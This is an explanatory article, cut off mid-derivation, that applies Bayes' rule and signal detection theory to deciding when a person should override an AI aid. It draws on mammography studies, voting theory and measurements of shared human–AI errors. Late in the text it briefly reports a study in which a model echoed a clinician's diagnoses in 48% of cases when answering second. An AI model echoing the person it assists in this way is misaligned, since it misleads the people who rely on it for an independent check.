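# When to override an AI aid: a Bayesian and signal-detection analysis

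## What has to be known before one can say whether to override an AI aid?

An AI aid is an AI or other automated system whose recommendation a person may accept or reject. Overriding the aid means acting against its recommendation. Radiologists face this choice when software marks a mammogram they had thought was clean, pilots face it when a cockpit alarm sounds, and chatbot users face it when they decide whether to believe an answer. Whether overriding is wise depends on probabilities and on the consequences of each possible choice. Two bodies of theory deal with these. Bayes' rule is the formula for how far a piece of evidence should shift a probability. Signal detection theory, developed in the mid-twentieth century, describes how an observer tells one state of the world from another when the evidence is noisy.

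Some radiologists in German breast screening have to decide whether to override an AI aid. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 sites where radiologists could choose to work with an AI system. A radiologist using the system reads the images first. If the radiologist sees nothing suspicious but the software rates the images as highly suspicious, an alert marks the suspect region, and the radiologist must accept or reject the alert. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts they saw and overrode the rest.

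To choose well, the radiologist needs several quantities that do not come with the alert. Two of them are accuracies, the share of cases that the aid (*a*) and the unaided person (*h*) each get right. These are not enough to settle whose answer to accept when the two disagree. Suppose that *h* = 0.8, that one case in ten has the condition, and that the aid returns "absent" for every case. The aid is then more accurate than the person, with *a* = 0.9, but nobody should change their mind because of its answer, which is the same whether or not the condition is present.

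The radiologist also needs to know the base rate, which is the share of all cases in which the condition is present. In the German programme, doctors diagnosed cancer in 6.2 of every 1,000 women. The radiologist must also consider how serious each kind of error is. Few people would weigh a missed cancer and a needless recall for further tests equally, so a radiologist may rightly accept an alert that is probably false. The last thing to know is error dependence, which is whether the person and the aid are wrong on the same cases more or less often than chance would produce. A second reader helps less if they tend to miss the same faint lesions as the first.

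The last thing to know is how certain the radiologist's judgement and the aid's output are for this particular woman. Recognising the marked region as an old scar gives the radiologist more information than the fact that she is right 80% of the time, and a suspicion score of 99% from the aid is more informative than an alert alone.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a racehorse whose odds of winning are 7 to 5 has a 7/12 chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) gives the rule in a form that amounts to one multiplication:

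odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how often this evidence turns up when the claim is true, divided by how often it turns up when the claim is false. The posterior probability is the odds after taking this evidence into account, expressed as a probability.

Arbital's *Introduction to Bayes' rule* gives an example in which 20 out of 100 students are sick, so the prior odds of sickness are 1 to 4. A test comes up positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises the odds to 3 to 4, a probability of 43%. Counting students gives the same answer, since 18 sick students and 24 healthy ones test positive, and 18 out of 42 is 43%. A negative result has a likelihood ratio of 10% over 70%, or 1/7, which lowers the odds to 1 to 28, a probability of about 3%.

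If only one student in a hundred has the disease, the odds of disease after a positive result on the same test are 3 to 99, a probability of about 3%. A radiologist therefore has to know how common the disease is, as well as how good the software is, to tell what an alert means.

An aid's recommendation and the person's own reading are both evidence in this sense. When they conflict, the same rule gives the probability that the aid is wrong.

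### Hits, false alarms and the cutoff

A yes-or-no judgement has four possible outcomes. When the condition is present, answering "present" is a hit and answering "absent" is a miss. When the condition is absent, answering "present" is a false alarm and answering "absent" is a correct rejection. Two rates are enough to describe all four outcomes. The hit rate is the share of present cases called present, and the false-alarm rate is the share of absent cases called present. The hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate is the likelihood ratio of a "present" answer.

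Signal detection theory models where the two rates come from. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* starts with someone looking down a foggy street, unsure whether a person is approaching. The model combines the sound of footsteps, a faint outline and a smell of perfume into a single number, the strength of the evidence. That number varies from night to night even when the facts stay the same. Over many nights, its values form two bell curves, one for when nobody is there and another, further to the right, for when somebody is. The curves overlap, so a middling number could have come from either.

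Two quantities describe the observer. Discriminability (d′, pronounced "d prime") is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations. The cutoff, also called the criterion, is the strength of evidence above which the observer answers "present". Lowering the cutoff increases both hits and false alarms but doesn't change d′.

Anyone who has the two rates can work back to d′:

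d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion to the point on a standard bell curve with that proportion of the area to its left. In Landy's example, an observer scores 47 hits in 60 cases where the signal is present and 21 false alarms in 60 where it is absent. The hit and false-alarm rates are 0.783 and 0.35. Their z values are 0.784 and −0.385, and the difference between these, d′, is 1.17. The cutoff lies 0.385 standard deviations above the peak of the "absent" curve.

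The formula has two weaknesses. First, it gives infinity for a rate of 0% or 100%, which is a problem when an aid happens to make no mistakes in a short trial. One standard correction adds half a case to each of the four counts, which lowers d′ only to 1.15 in Landy's example. Second, the formula assumes that the two curves are equally wide. If they aren't, the same observer will seem to have a different d′ at each cutoff.

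Figures from British screening make the difference between d′ and cutoff concrete. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compares Google's mammography system with the first human reader on 115,973 mammograms, with 39 months of follow-up. The system had a hit rate of 54.1% and a false-alarm rate of 5.7%, the human reader 43.7% and 4.8%. These rates work out at a d′ of 1.68 for the system and 1.51 for the reader. Consider next a person with h = 0.8 who has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. That person's d′ is also 1.68. If one case in a hundred has the condition, though, Google's rates give an accuracy of 94% and the person's give 80%. The whole gap comes from the cutoff, since the two separate present from absent cases equally well. (An aid with a = 0.9, a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10% has a d′ of 2.56,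 which is a real advantage.)

### Two questions with the same mathematics

The observer in the theory can be a human or a machine, so human, machine and joint performance can be measured on a common scale. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000), in *Fuzzy signal detection theory*, count this among the theory's advantages. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modeled human and machine together for settings such as automated factories, flight decks and power-plant control rooms, where an automatic monitor raises an alert and a human operator then examines the data and confirms or dismisses it. In their model, the operator and the monitor receive partly the same information through noisy channels. Designers usually set the monitor's cutoff to give the best hit and false-alarm rates for the monitor alone, but Sorkin and Woods showed that this setting is not the best one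 for the monitor and operator together.

In *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, Meyer and Kuchar (2020) express the joint discriminability of the person and the aid as a function of five quantities: the d′ of each, the cutoff of each, and the correlation between the information the two receive. The base rate and the costs then determine the person's optimal cutoff, which is lower after the aid answers "present" than after it answers "absent".

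All of this work is about whether the condition is present. The aid's answer is one more clue to weigh with the rest, and one can do the whole analysis without using the word "override".

Newer work focuses on how well people can tell whether a particular recommendation is correct. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats the aid's error as the signal and the human overseer as the detector. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) adopts this approach but makes correct advice the signal, so following correct advice is a hit and following wrong advice is a false alarm. The swap reverses the direction of the bias but does not change d′, which measures how well a person tells good advice from bad. Psychologists similarly ask people whether their own answers were right, which Landy calls the second-order task.

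The two questions are easy to confuse because they use the same terms. If the aid correctly reports no cancer and the radiologist follows it, the response is a correct rejection under the first question but a hit under Berger and colleagues' scoring. A d′ measured for one question doesn't carry over to the other either. A radiologist with a d′ of 1.5 for tumours may have a far lower d′ for judging the aid's advice, since the aid's mistakes may fall on the images the radiologist finds hard.

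Cases in which the person and the aid agree from the start are of little use for the second question. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that one cannot infer reliance from them, because the person would have given that answer anyway.

Neither question depends on how the aid works inside, because the analysis needs only the aid's error rates. Berger and colleagues draw on ten data sets that include skin lesions, colonoscopies, deepfake videos, hotel reviews, news headlines and predictions of rearrest. The aid for hotel reviews was a simple linear classifier with an accuracy of 87%, and the one for rearrest was a regression model with an accuracy of 67%. Language models are aids too, and In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* assumes that users of ChatGPT have noticed its errors. Free text often has no condition that is either present or absent, so the second question is the one to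 ask, and someone must first decide what counts as a correct answer. Langer and colleagues raise the same issue for fairness, where the overseer has to choose a standard before looking for violations.

The rates have to come from the setting where the aid is used. When Google's mammography system ran on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites, the data had shifted enough that its threshold needed resetting.

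### A sound decision can turn out badly

Suppose that, after considering all the evidence, a person puts the chance that the aid is wrong at 60%, and that wrongly overriding it would be as bad as wrongly following it. The person should override. The aid will turn out to be right in 40% of such cases, and the override will then look foolish, but it was still the better choice given what the person knew.

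The German alerts show the same thing when the advice is accepted. Of the 1,077 alerts that radiologists accepted, 541 led to a recall for further tests and 204 (19%) to a cancer diagnosis. This does not show that the radiologists trusted the alerts too readily. Cancer was found in only 0.6% of all the women screened, and a suspicious reading leads first to a conference with colleagues, who recalled only half of these women.

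Much of the research on reliance nevertheless judges individual choices by their outcomes. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. By that definition, a person who has no evidence of their own and always follows an aid with a = 0.9 will over-rely in ten cases out of a hundred, even though they had no better policy available. Overriding ten of the hundred cases at random would, on average, catch one of the aid's errors and spoil nine correct answers, lowering accuracy from 90% to 82%. A person who rejects everything catches every error, so a test of such skills must measure both catching errors and leaving correct output alone, as *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) rightly concludes.

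*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models the choice as it looks beforehand. A rational person in this model compares the aid's probability of being right with their own, discounting their own for the effort of working out the case. They may therefore accept the aid's answer even when their own would have been slightly more likely to be right. An employer or a patient may not be happy with that, and the paper treats this as a misalignment that better incentives should correct.

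Nobody can calculate how likely an AI aid is to be wrong without knowing its hit rate and false-alarm rate. A few hundred graded cases yield both rates, but one bad outcome is weak evidence about the decision behind it.

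## When a person and an aid disagree, how likely is the aid to be wrong?

Suppose an aid and a person each judge the same 100 yes-or-no cases. The aid gets 90 right (*a* = 0.9) and the person gets 80 right (*h* = 0.8). Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the person does equally well on the cases the aid gets right and on the cases it gets wrong. The person then gets 72 right and 18 wrong among the 90 cases the aid gets right, and 8 right and 2 wrong among the 10 it gets wrong.

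With only two possible answers, the two disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong. That happens in 18 + 8 = 26 cases, and the aid is the one in error in 8 of them, or 31%. In general:

P(aid wrong | disagreement) = (1 − *a*)*h* / [(1 − *a*)*h* + *a*(1 − *h*)]

The top line is the probability that the aid is wrong and the person right. The bottom line adds the probability of the reverse. The result is simpler in odds:

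odds that the aid is wrong = odds(*h*) / odds(*a*)

The person's odds of being right are 4 to 1 and the aid's are 9 to 1, so when they disagree, the odds that the aid is wrong are 4 to 9, which is again a probability of 31%.

When the person and the aid disagree, the aid's chance of being wrong rises from 10% to 31%, and the person's rises from 20% to 69%. Their overall accuracies, 90% for the aid (*a* = 0.9) and 80% for the person, cannot both apply to a disagreement, because exactly one of them is right and their chances of being right must add up to 100%. The overall error rates are averages over all cases, including the 74 out of 100 in which the two agree. Both are wrong in only 2 of those 74 cases, or 2.7%.

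The table keeps the person at *h* = 0.8 and varies the aid.

| Aid's accuracy (*a*) | Aid's overall error rate | Cases in which they disagree | Aid wrong when they disagree | Both wrong when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 30% | 38% | 63% | 9.7% |
| 0.75 | 25% | 35% | 57% | 7.7% |
| 0.80 | 20% | 32% | 50% | 5.9% |
| 0.85 | 15% | 29% | 41% | 4.2% |
| 0.90 | 10% | 26% | 31% | 2.7% |
| 0.95 | 5% | 23% | 17% | 1.3% |
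| 0.99 | 1% | 21% | 4% | 0.3% |

The middle column shows that an aid with *a* = 0.99 contradicts this person almost as often as an aid with *a* = 0.95, because most of the disagreements come from the person's own mistakes. Someone who judges an aid by how often it contradicts them would hardly notice the improvement, although it cuts the chance that the aid is wrong in a disagreement from 17% to 4%.

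### Why the more accurate party should win

When the two disagree, the aid is more likely to be right than wrong exactly when *h* is smaller than *a*. If both kinds of error are equally bad and the person knows nothing else about the case, every disagreement should therefore be settled in favor of whichever is more accurate. Following the aid in all 26 disputed cases gives 90 correct answers out of 100, overriding it in all of them gives 80, and tossing a coin gives 85 on average.

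So the person's yes or no alone cannot raise accuracy above the aid's 90%. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general result for groups of language models. The best way of combining independent answers is more accurate than the best member alone only if the other members can together outweigh that member. In a group of two, the weaker member can never outweigh the stronger one.

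The person's answer is still useful for finding the doubtful cases. If someone has time to check 26 of 100 cases thoroughly, checking the disputed ones will catch 8 of the aid's 10 errors, while checking 26 at random will catch 2 or 3.

The data from Berger and colleagues allow a rough test of the formula on real people. Across their ten data sets, the aids were right in 77% of cases and wrong in 23%. People and aids disagreed in about a third of cases. They disagreed and the aid was right in 21% of all cases, and they disagreed and the aid was wrong in 13%, so the aid was wrong in about 38% of disagreements. The eight-point difference between 21% and 13% must equal the difference between the aids' accuracy and people's, so people were right about 69% of the time. From accuracies of 77% and 69%, the formula predicts that the aid is wrong in 40% of disagreements, close to the observed 38%.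 But it predicts disagreement in 40% of cases instead of 33%, which suggests that people and aids tended to fail on the same cases.

### The direction of the disagreement

The 31% combines cases where only the aid answers "present" with cases where only the person does. These cases are very different when the condition is rare.

In an example with 10,000 cases and a base rate of 1%, the aid has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. The person's rates are 80% and 20%, so their accuracies are still 0.9 and 0.8. Their errors are independent among the cases where the signal is present and among those where it is absent.

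| Aid | Person | Cases | Condition present | Chance that the aid is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| present | present | 270 | 72 (27%) | 73% |
| present | absent | 810 | 18 (2.2%) | 97.8% |
| absent | present | 1,790 | 8 (0.4%) | 0.4% |
| absent | absent | 7,130 | 2 (0.03%) | 0.03% |

When the two disagree, the aid is almost always wrong if it answers "present" and almost never wrong if it answers "absent". It is wrong in 800 of all 2,600 disagreements, or 31%, but the risk in any single disagreement is far from 31%.

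Bayes' rule explains the asymmetry. The odds of the condition start at 1 to 99. A "present" from the aid multiplies them by 9 and an "absent" from the person divides them by 4, so they end at 2.25 to 99. Swapping the two answers gives 0.44 to 99. The aid's answer shifts the odds more than the person's in both directions, but neither shifts them nearly enough to offset the starting odds of 1 to 99.

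The rule of trusting the more accurate party therefore works only for middling base rates. With these hit and false-alarm rates, the aid is more likely to be right in any disagreement when the base rate is between 31% and 69%. Below 31%, whichever of the two says "absent" is more likely to be right, even if it is the less accurate one. Above 69%, whichever says "present" is more likely to be right.

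If the condition is cancer, a 2.2% chance of it may still be reason enough to recheck the 810 cases that only the aid flagged, because missing a cancer is much worse than a needless recall.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar calculation for a disease that one person in a thousand has. The doctor and the AI each have a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. If only one of them is consulted and the answer is positive, the chance of disease is 6.5%. A second positive answer, from the other, raises it to 83.1%. A negative answer from the other lowers it to 2.1%, about a third of what it was after the first answer alone.

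The same pattern appears in a German screening unit. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, had two radiologists read the mammograms of 15,356 women without seeing the software's result. One can work out the disagreements from their totals, counting the radiologists as answering "present" if either of them found something suspicious:

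| Software | Radiologists | Women | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| suspicious | suspicious | 362 | 92 (25%) |
| suspicious | clear | 861 | 10 (1.2%) |
| clear | suspicious | 1,041 | 13 (1.2%) |

When the software flagged a possible cancer and the radiologists did not, the software was wrong 98.8% of the time. When only the radiologists flagged one, it was wrong 1.2% of the time. Its error rate across all disagreements was 45%, which is far from the rate for either type. The counts may leave out some cancers, because women whom the consensus conference sent home without further tests were counted as healthy.

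When a condition is rare, overall accuracy is also a poor measure of who is better at finding it. In *Screening mammography performance according to breast density*, radiologists cleared 77.6% of healthy women and an AI system cleared 93.0%. Since nearly all the women were healthy, these figures are almost the same as the overall accuracies, and the formula then implies that the AI is wrong in only 21% of disagreements. But the AI's advantage came entirely from raising fewer false alarms, since the radiologists found 69.9% of the cancers and the AI 67.1%, a difference too small to favour either.

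### More than two possible answers

When a question has more than two possible answers, a person and an aid that disagree may both be wrong. A dermatologist may be choosing among a dozen diagnoses, and someone asking a chatbot for the date of an event has hundreds of possible answers.

Ai and colleagues treat the case of *K* options. They shuffle the order of the options, which makes each position equally likely to hold the right answer and spreads an agent's wrong answers evenly over the other *K* − 1 positions. Two agents with independent errors then give different wrong answers with probability (1 − *a*)(1 − *h*)(*K* − 2)/(*K* − 1). For the running example this yields:

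| Number of options | Aid right when they disagree | Person right | Neither right | Both wrong when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69% | 31% | 0% | 2.7% |
| 4 | 66% | 29% | 5% | 0.9% |
| Very many | 64% | 29% | 7% | about 0% |

With more options, agreement is stronger evidence that the answer is right, because two independent judges are less likely to choose the same wrong answer. When the person and the aid disagree, the aid's answer is right 9 times for every 4 times the person's is, regardless of *K*.

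When a question has many possible answers, the aid can be more likely wrong than right and still have the better answer. Suppose the aid is right 60% of the time and the person 50%, on questions with very many possible answers. When they disagree, the aid is right in 43% of cases, the person in 29%, and neither in the remaining 29%. A person who substitutes their own answer therefore lowers the chance of being right from 43% to 29%. If there is time, it is sensible to look the answer up.

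People make some mistakes more often than others. A birdwatcher, for example, may often mistake a crow for a raven but rarely for a robin. *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (2021) accounts for this with a confusion matrix, a table of how often a person gives each answer for each correct answer. The method multiplies the aid's probability for each option by how often the person gives their present answer when that option is true, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

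Suppose a birdwatcher mistakes 30% of crows for ravens and 1% of crows for robins, and correctly identifies 80% of ravens and 90% of robins. The aid gives a 90% chance of a crow and 10% of a raven, but the birdwatcher answers "raven". Multiplying each chance by how often the birdwatcher calls that species a raven gives 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 for a crow and 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 for a raven, so the probability of a crow is 77%. If the aid instead gives 90% to a crow and 10% to a robin, and the birdwatcher answers "robin", the products are 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the probability of a robin is 91%. The aid gave a crow the same 90% chance both times, but the birdwatcher should accept its answer in the first case and override it in the second.

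A single table per person is enough only if, given the true answer, the person's mistakes are independent of the aid's output, as *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) points out. Otherwise, each person needs a separate table for each output the aid might give.

### Several people, several aids

Often more than two opinions are available. A patient can see a second doctor, and a programmer can put the same question to three chatbots. The mathematics of pooling such votes goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 theorem about majority votes on questions with two answers, such as guilt or innocence (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Jury Theorems*). If every voter is independently right more than half the time, and equally often, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983) reports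 that when each voter is right 80% of the time, 13 voters are enough to make the majority right more than 99% of the time.

A simple majority wastes information when some voters are better than others. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, worked out how to weight the votes of people who share a goal but differ in ability, such as the department heads of a firm. The best weight for each voter is the logarithm of their odds of being right:

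weight = ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)]

Here *p* is the voter's accuracy and ln is the natural logarithm. The group chooses the side with the larger total weight. This is Bayes' rule again, since adding the logarithms of odds is equivalent to multiplying the odds. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, write the odds that one side is right as the product of its members' odds divided by the product of the other side's. For one person against one aid, this is the disagreement formula.

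An aid with *a* = 0.9 has a weight of 2.20, and a person with *h* = 0.8 has a weight of 1.39. One such person cannot outvote the aid, but two can, with a joint weight of 2.77. If both contradict it, the odds that the aid is wrong are 16 to 9, or 64%. Letting two people overrule the aid raises accuracy from 90% to 92.8%. Once the aid's accuracy passes 16/17, about 94%, the two should defer to it. With four options, the weight becomes ln[(*K* − 1)*p* / (1 − *p*)] in Ai and colleagues' analysis, and two people who agree should overrule the aid until its accuracy reaches 98%, because they are unlikely to have picked the same wrong answer by chance.

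In practice, a second person's agreement is weaker evidence against the aid than it would be if people's errors were independent. Berger and colleagues brought in a second person whenever the first disagreed with the aid. The second person sided with the first in 47% of the disputes in which the aid was wrong and in 29% of those in which it was right. These disputes made up 13% and 21% of all cases, respectively, so when two people both opposed the aid, they were right only about half the time. If their errors had been independent, they would have been right 60% of the time.

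Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, show how much weighting votes can matter. Suppose five people have accuracies of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. The group is right 90% of the time if one of the two best members decides alone, 87.7% with a simple majority, and 92.7% with good weights. With those weights, the two best members decide whenever they agree, and the other three break the tie when they don't.

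In another of their examples, three people have accuracies of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70. The best rule is to always follow the third person, whose weight is greater than the other two's combined. If the first person's accuracy rises from 0.55 to 0.65, the best rule becomes a simple majority. An aid in the third person's position can therefore go from deciding every case to having one of three equal votes because someone else improved slightly, even though its own weight is unchanged.

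Shapley and Grofman note that when one option is likelier at the outset, each person keeps the same weight but the less likely option needs a larger majority. A base rate of 1% has the same effect as an extra voter with a weight of ln 99 = 4.60 who always votes "absent". The aid and the person have a combined weight of 3.58, so the condition is still probably absent when both call it present. If a second person with the same weight also calls it present, the total rises to 4.97 and the condition is more likely present than absent.

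### What one has to know about the aid and the case

All these numbers depend on knowing how accurate the aid and the person are, but usually we have only their track records. Berend and Kontorovich show that if every accuracy from 0% to 100% seemed equally likely beforehand, we can allow for this by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each record before working out the odds. An aid that got 9 out of 10 test cases right then has odds of 10 to 2 instead of 9 to 1. Against a person who got 80 out of 100 right, it is wrong in 44% of disagreements, compared with 31% using the raw percentages. If an aid got 10 out of 10 right, its raw odds are infinite, which would mean never overriding it, but its corrected odds are 11 to 1.

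Short records make weights computed from raw percentages unreliable. In Berend and Kontorovich's simulations with committees of five, these weights needed about 60 test cases per member before they did better than a cruder rule that used each member's margin over 50%. The corrected weights beat both throughout.

When nobody has graded the answers, one can still estimate accuracy from patterns of agreement. Grofman and colleagues report that one can estimate each group member's accuracy from how often that member agrees with the majority, and Ai and colleagues estimate the accuracy of language models from their agreement with one another. One person and one aid are too few for this, because they would agree in 74% of cases whether the aid was right 90% of the time and the person 80%, or the other way round.

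The case must also be typical of those on which the accuracies were measured. If a radiologist recognises a kind of image on which the aid is right only 60% of the time while she is still right 80% of the time, the aid is wrong in 73% of their disagreements over such images, even though it is more accurate than she is overall. In Lehnen and colleagues' study, the software found 33 of the 36 cancers that showed up as distorted tissue without calcium specks, while an average radiologist found 24. Of the 35 cancers that appeared as a plain dense mass, the software found 29 and an average radiologist 28. A radiologist can see whether she is looking at a distortion or a mass, and she has more reason to defer to the software about whether a distortion is cancer than about whether a mass is.

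The hardest assumption to defend is that the person and the aid err independently. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that assuming voters are independent is in fundamental tension with assuming they are competent. One reason to expect this tension is that cases vary in difficulty. When easy and hard cases are mixed, the person and the aid will both tend to fail on the hard ones, so their errors are correlated. Among the hard cases alone, their errors may be independent, but both are less accurate than their averages suggest.

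An organisation that keeps records can avoid the assumption by counting how often the aid was wrong in past disagreements. A thousand graded cases like those in the running example would include about 260 disagreements, enough to estimate the 31% to within about six percentage points. For a rare condition, the organisation should count disagreements where only the aid flagged the condition separately from those where only the person did, which takes far more cases. Lehnen and colleagues screened more than 15,000 women and found only 10 cancers flagged by the software alone and 13 flagged by the radiologists alone.

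## What changes when the person and the aid make the same mistakes?

In the running example, the aid is wrong in 31% of disagreements only if its errors are independent of the person's. Suppose instead that the aid still gets 90 cases in 100 right and the person 80, but that they tend to fail on the same cases. Let *q* be the share of cases that both get right. The person alone is right in *h* − *q* of all cases and the aid alone in *a* − *q*, so when the two disagree:

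odds that the aid is wrong = (*h* − *q*) / (*a* − *q*)

If the errors are independent, *q* is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and the odds are 0.08 to 0.18, or 4 to 9, as before. But the same two accuracies allow any *q* from 0.70 to 0.80.

| Both right (*q*) | Correlation of errors | Cases in which they disagree | Aid wrong when they disagree | Both wrong when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | −0.17 | 30% | 33% | 0% |
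| 0.72 | 0 | 26% | 31% | 2.7% |
| 0.74 | 0.17 | 22% | 27% | 5.1% |
| 0.76 | 0.33 | 18% | 22% | 7.3% |
| 0.78 | 0.50 | 14% | 14% | 9.3% |
| 0.80 | 0.67 | 10% | 0% | 11.1% |

When *q* rises from 0.72 to 0.78, the cases that only the person gets right fall from 8 to 2 in a hundred, and the cases that only the aid gets right fall from 18 to 12. The person's cases fall by a larger proportion, so the odds in favour of the aid rise from 2.25 to 1 to 6 to 1. At *q* = 0.80, the person is never right when the aid is wrong, so every override is a mistake.

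The 12 cases that change from disagreement to agreement include 6 in which both the person and the aid are wrong. Agreement is therefore more common, but it is weaker evidence that the answer is right. Someone who rechecks only the disputed cases would find 8 of the aid's 10 errors if the errors were independent, but only 2 at *q* = 0.78.

The opposite happens when the person and the aid tend to make errors on different cases. At *q* = 0.70 they are never both wrong, so any answer they agree on must be right. The chance that the aid is wrong when they disagree hardly changes, though, because the person was already right on 8 of the aid's 10 errors and can be right on only two more.

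When the person and the aid tend to make the same mistakes, the more accurate of the two is always more likely to be right in a disagreement than if their errors were independent. If the person were right 90% of the time and the aid 80%, the aid would be wrong in 69% of disagreements with independent errors and in 86% at *q* = 0.78. If they were equally accurate, the aid would be wrong in 50% of disagreements at any *q*.

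Differences in difficulty between cases cannot raise *q* above 0.75 if the person and the aid err independently on any given case and the person never does worse than a coin toss. Under these conditions, the person is wrong on at most half of the aid's errors, so the aid is wrong in at least 25% of disagreements. A higher *q* requires cases that mislead the person, such as a scar that looks like a tumour, and that the aid also tends to get wrong.

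### How often people and current models fail together

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared committees of three people with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 on 3,957 questions, such as whether a household robot should refuse a task or whether a chatbot is lying. Each committee's answer was the most common answer among its members. The committees were right on 62.5% of the questions and Sonnet on 65.3%. Both were wrong on 22%, but if their errors were independent, both would have been wrong on only 13%.

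Because the two accuracies are so close, this overlap barely affects which side to believe. When exactly one side was right, Sonnet was wrong 45% of the time, compared with 47% if the errors had been independent. The overlap has a larger effect on the best score the pair could achieve. Someone who always knew which side to believe would have scored 78%, but would have scored 87% with independent errors.

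The correlation between the committees' errors and the models' was 0.41. In the running example, that correlation would give the aid a 19% chance of being wrong when it and the person disagree. Sonnet's errors had a correlation of 0.60 with those of Google's Gemini 3 Flash, so Gemini was a poorer check on Sonnet than people were, even though it was more accurate than they were.

Other tasks give very different results. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) compared two fine-tuned language models working together with the majority view of 48 experts on 89 pitches for management research. Both sides were right on 24 pitches, only the models on 32, only the experts on 13, and neither on 20. When exactly one side was right, the models were wrong 29% of the time, which is almost exactly what the formula for independent errors predicts.

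*Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* reports results close to the bottom row of the table. Claude Sonnet 4.5 diagnosed 36 of 40 cases correctly. A majority of the senior physicians got 23 right, all of them among the model's 36. A physician who sided with that majority whenever it disagreed with the model would have been wrong every time. The model made only four errors, so this could be luck, but independent errors would produce such a pattern only about 3% of the time.

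*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) found a weaker overlap between the mistakes of physicians and those of five language models from 2024 or earlier, using 2,133 written cases. Individual physicians listed the right diagnosis in 51% of all cases, but in only 30% to 38% of the cases that a given model missed.

Image-recognition researchers often measure shared mistakes with error consistency, which is 0 when errors coincide no more than chance would produce and 1 when they coincide completely. *LAION-C* (2025) reports values between 0.15 and 0.45 for people and vision models. With the accuracies of the running example, the aid would be wrong in 27% of disagreements at an error consistency of 0.15 and in 15% at 0.45. Pairs of people averaged 0.49 in *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), so a person may share more mistakes with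 a colleague than with a machine.

*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) compared forecasts by people and GPT-5. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96 on questions about future events and 0.22 on the results of social science experiments. The first figure probably exaggerates the resemblance, because any two forecasters of a yes-or-no event err in the same direction, too low if it happens and too high if it doesn't.

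*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) suggests that a language model trained on human text may pick up the mental shortcuts that mislead people, which would lead both to make some of the same mistakes. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that changing a single word in an everyday reasoning problem could make both people and models more or less accurate. Amoei and colleagues also cite a 1986 experiment in which 27 independently written versions of a program failed together far more often than expected by chance, which could happen if some inputs were harder than others.

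All these measurements compare judgements that people and machines made separately. The errors overlap more once one side has seen the other's answer. Shi and colleagues showed some raters three candidate answers from Sonnet, with reasons. On questions that Sonnet got wrong when working alone, the committees' accuracy was 20.6% with this help and 36.7% without it. Overall accuracy hardly differed, but shared errors went from 22% of all questions to 28%. (The raters may not have been randomly assigned, so differences between the groups could explain part of this.)

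The person can also influence the aid. In a randomised trial that Amoei and colleagues cite, a model repeated every diagnosis on the clinician's list in 48% of sampled cases when it answered after the clinician, and in 3% when it answered first.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Someone who overlooks the dependence between the person's errors and the AI's will trust their agreement too much. At *q* = 0.78, they would put the chance that both are wrong at 2.7% when it is 9.3%. Amin and colleagues study this mistake, known as correlation neglect, in a model where the person and the AI estimate an unknown quantity from a common pool of equally informative cues.

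The person averages the cues they have seen. The AI averages its own cues and gives the person only the result. The overlap coefficient, λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. It is close to 1 if the AI uses the same X-ray as the doctor and close to 0 if it uses records the doctor has never seen.

The marginal value of the AI's information is how much it would reduce the person's expected error if they used it perfectly. It grows with the number of cues the AI has and shrinks as the overlap or the person's own expertise increases. It is never negative, because a perfect reasoner can ignore useless advice.

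A person who neglects correlation knows how precise each estimate is but treats the AI's as entirely separate evidence, so every shared cue gets twice the weight it should. Squared error grows with the square of the weight, so a shared cue adds four units of noise where two separate cues would add two. Say that the person's background knowledge is worth *b* cues, that the person has seen *m* cues and the AI *n*, and that *s* of these are shared. The expected squared error, in units of the variance of one cue, is then:

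1/*T* + 2*s*/*T*², where *T* = *b* + *m* + *n*

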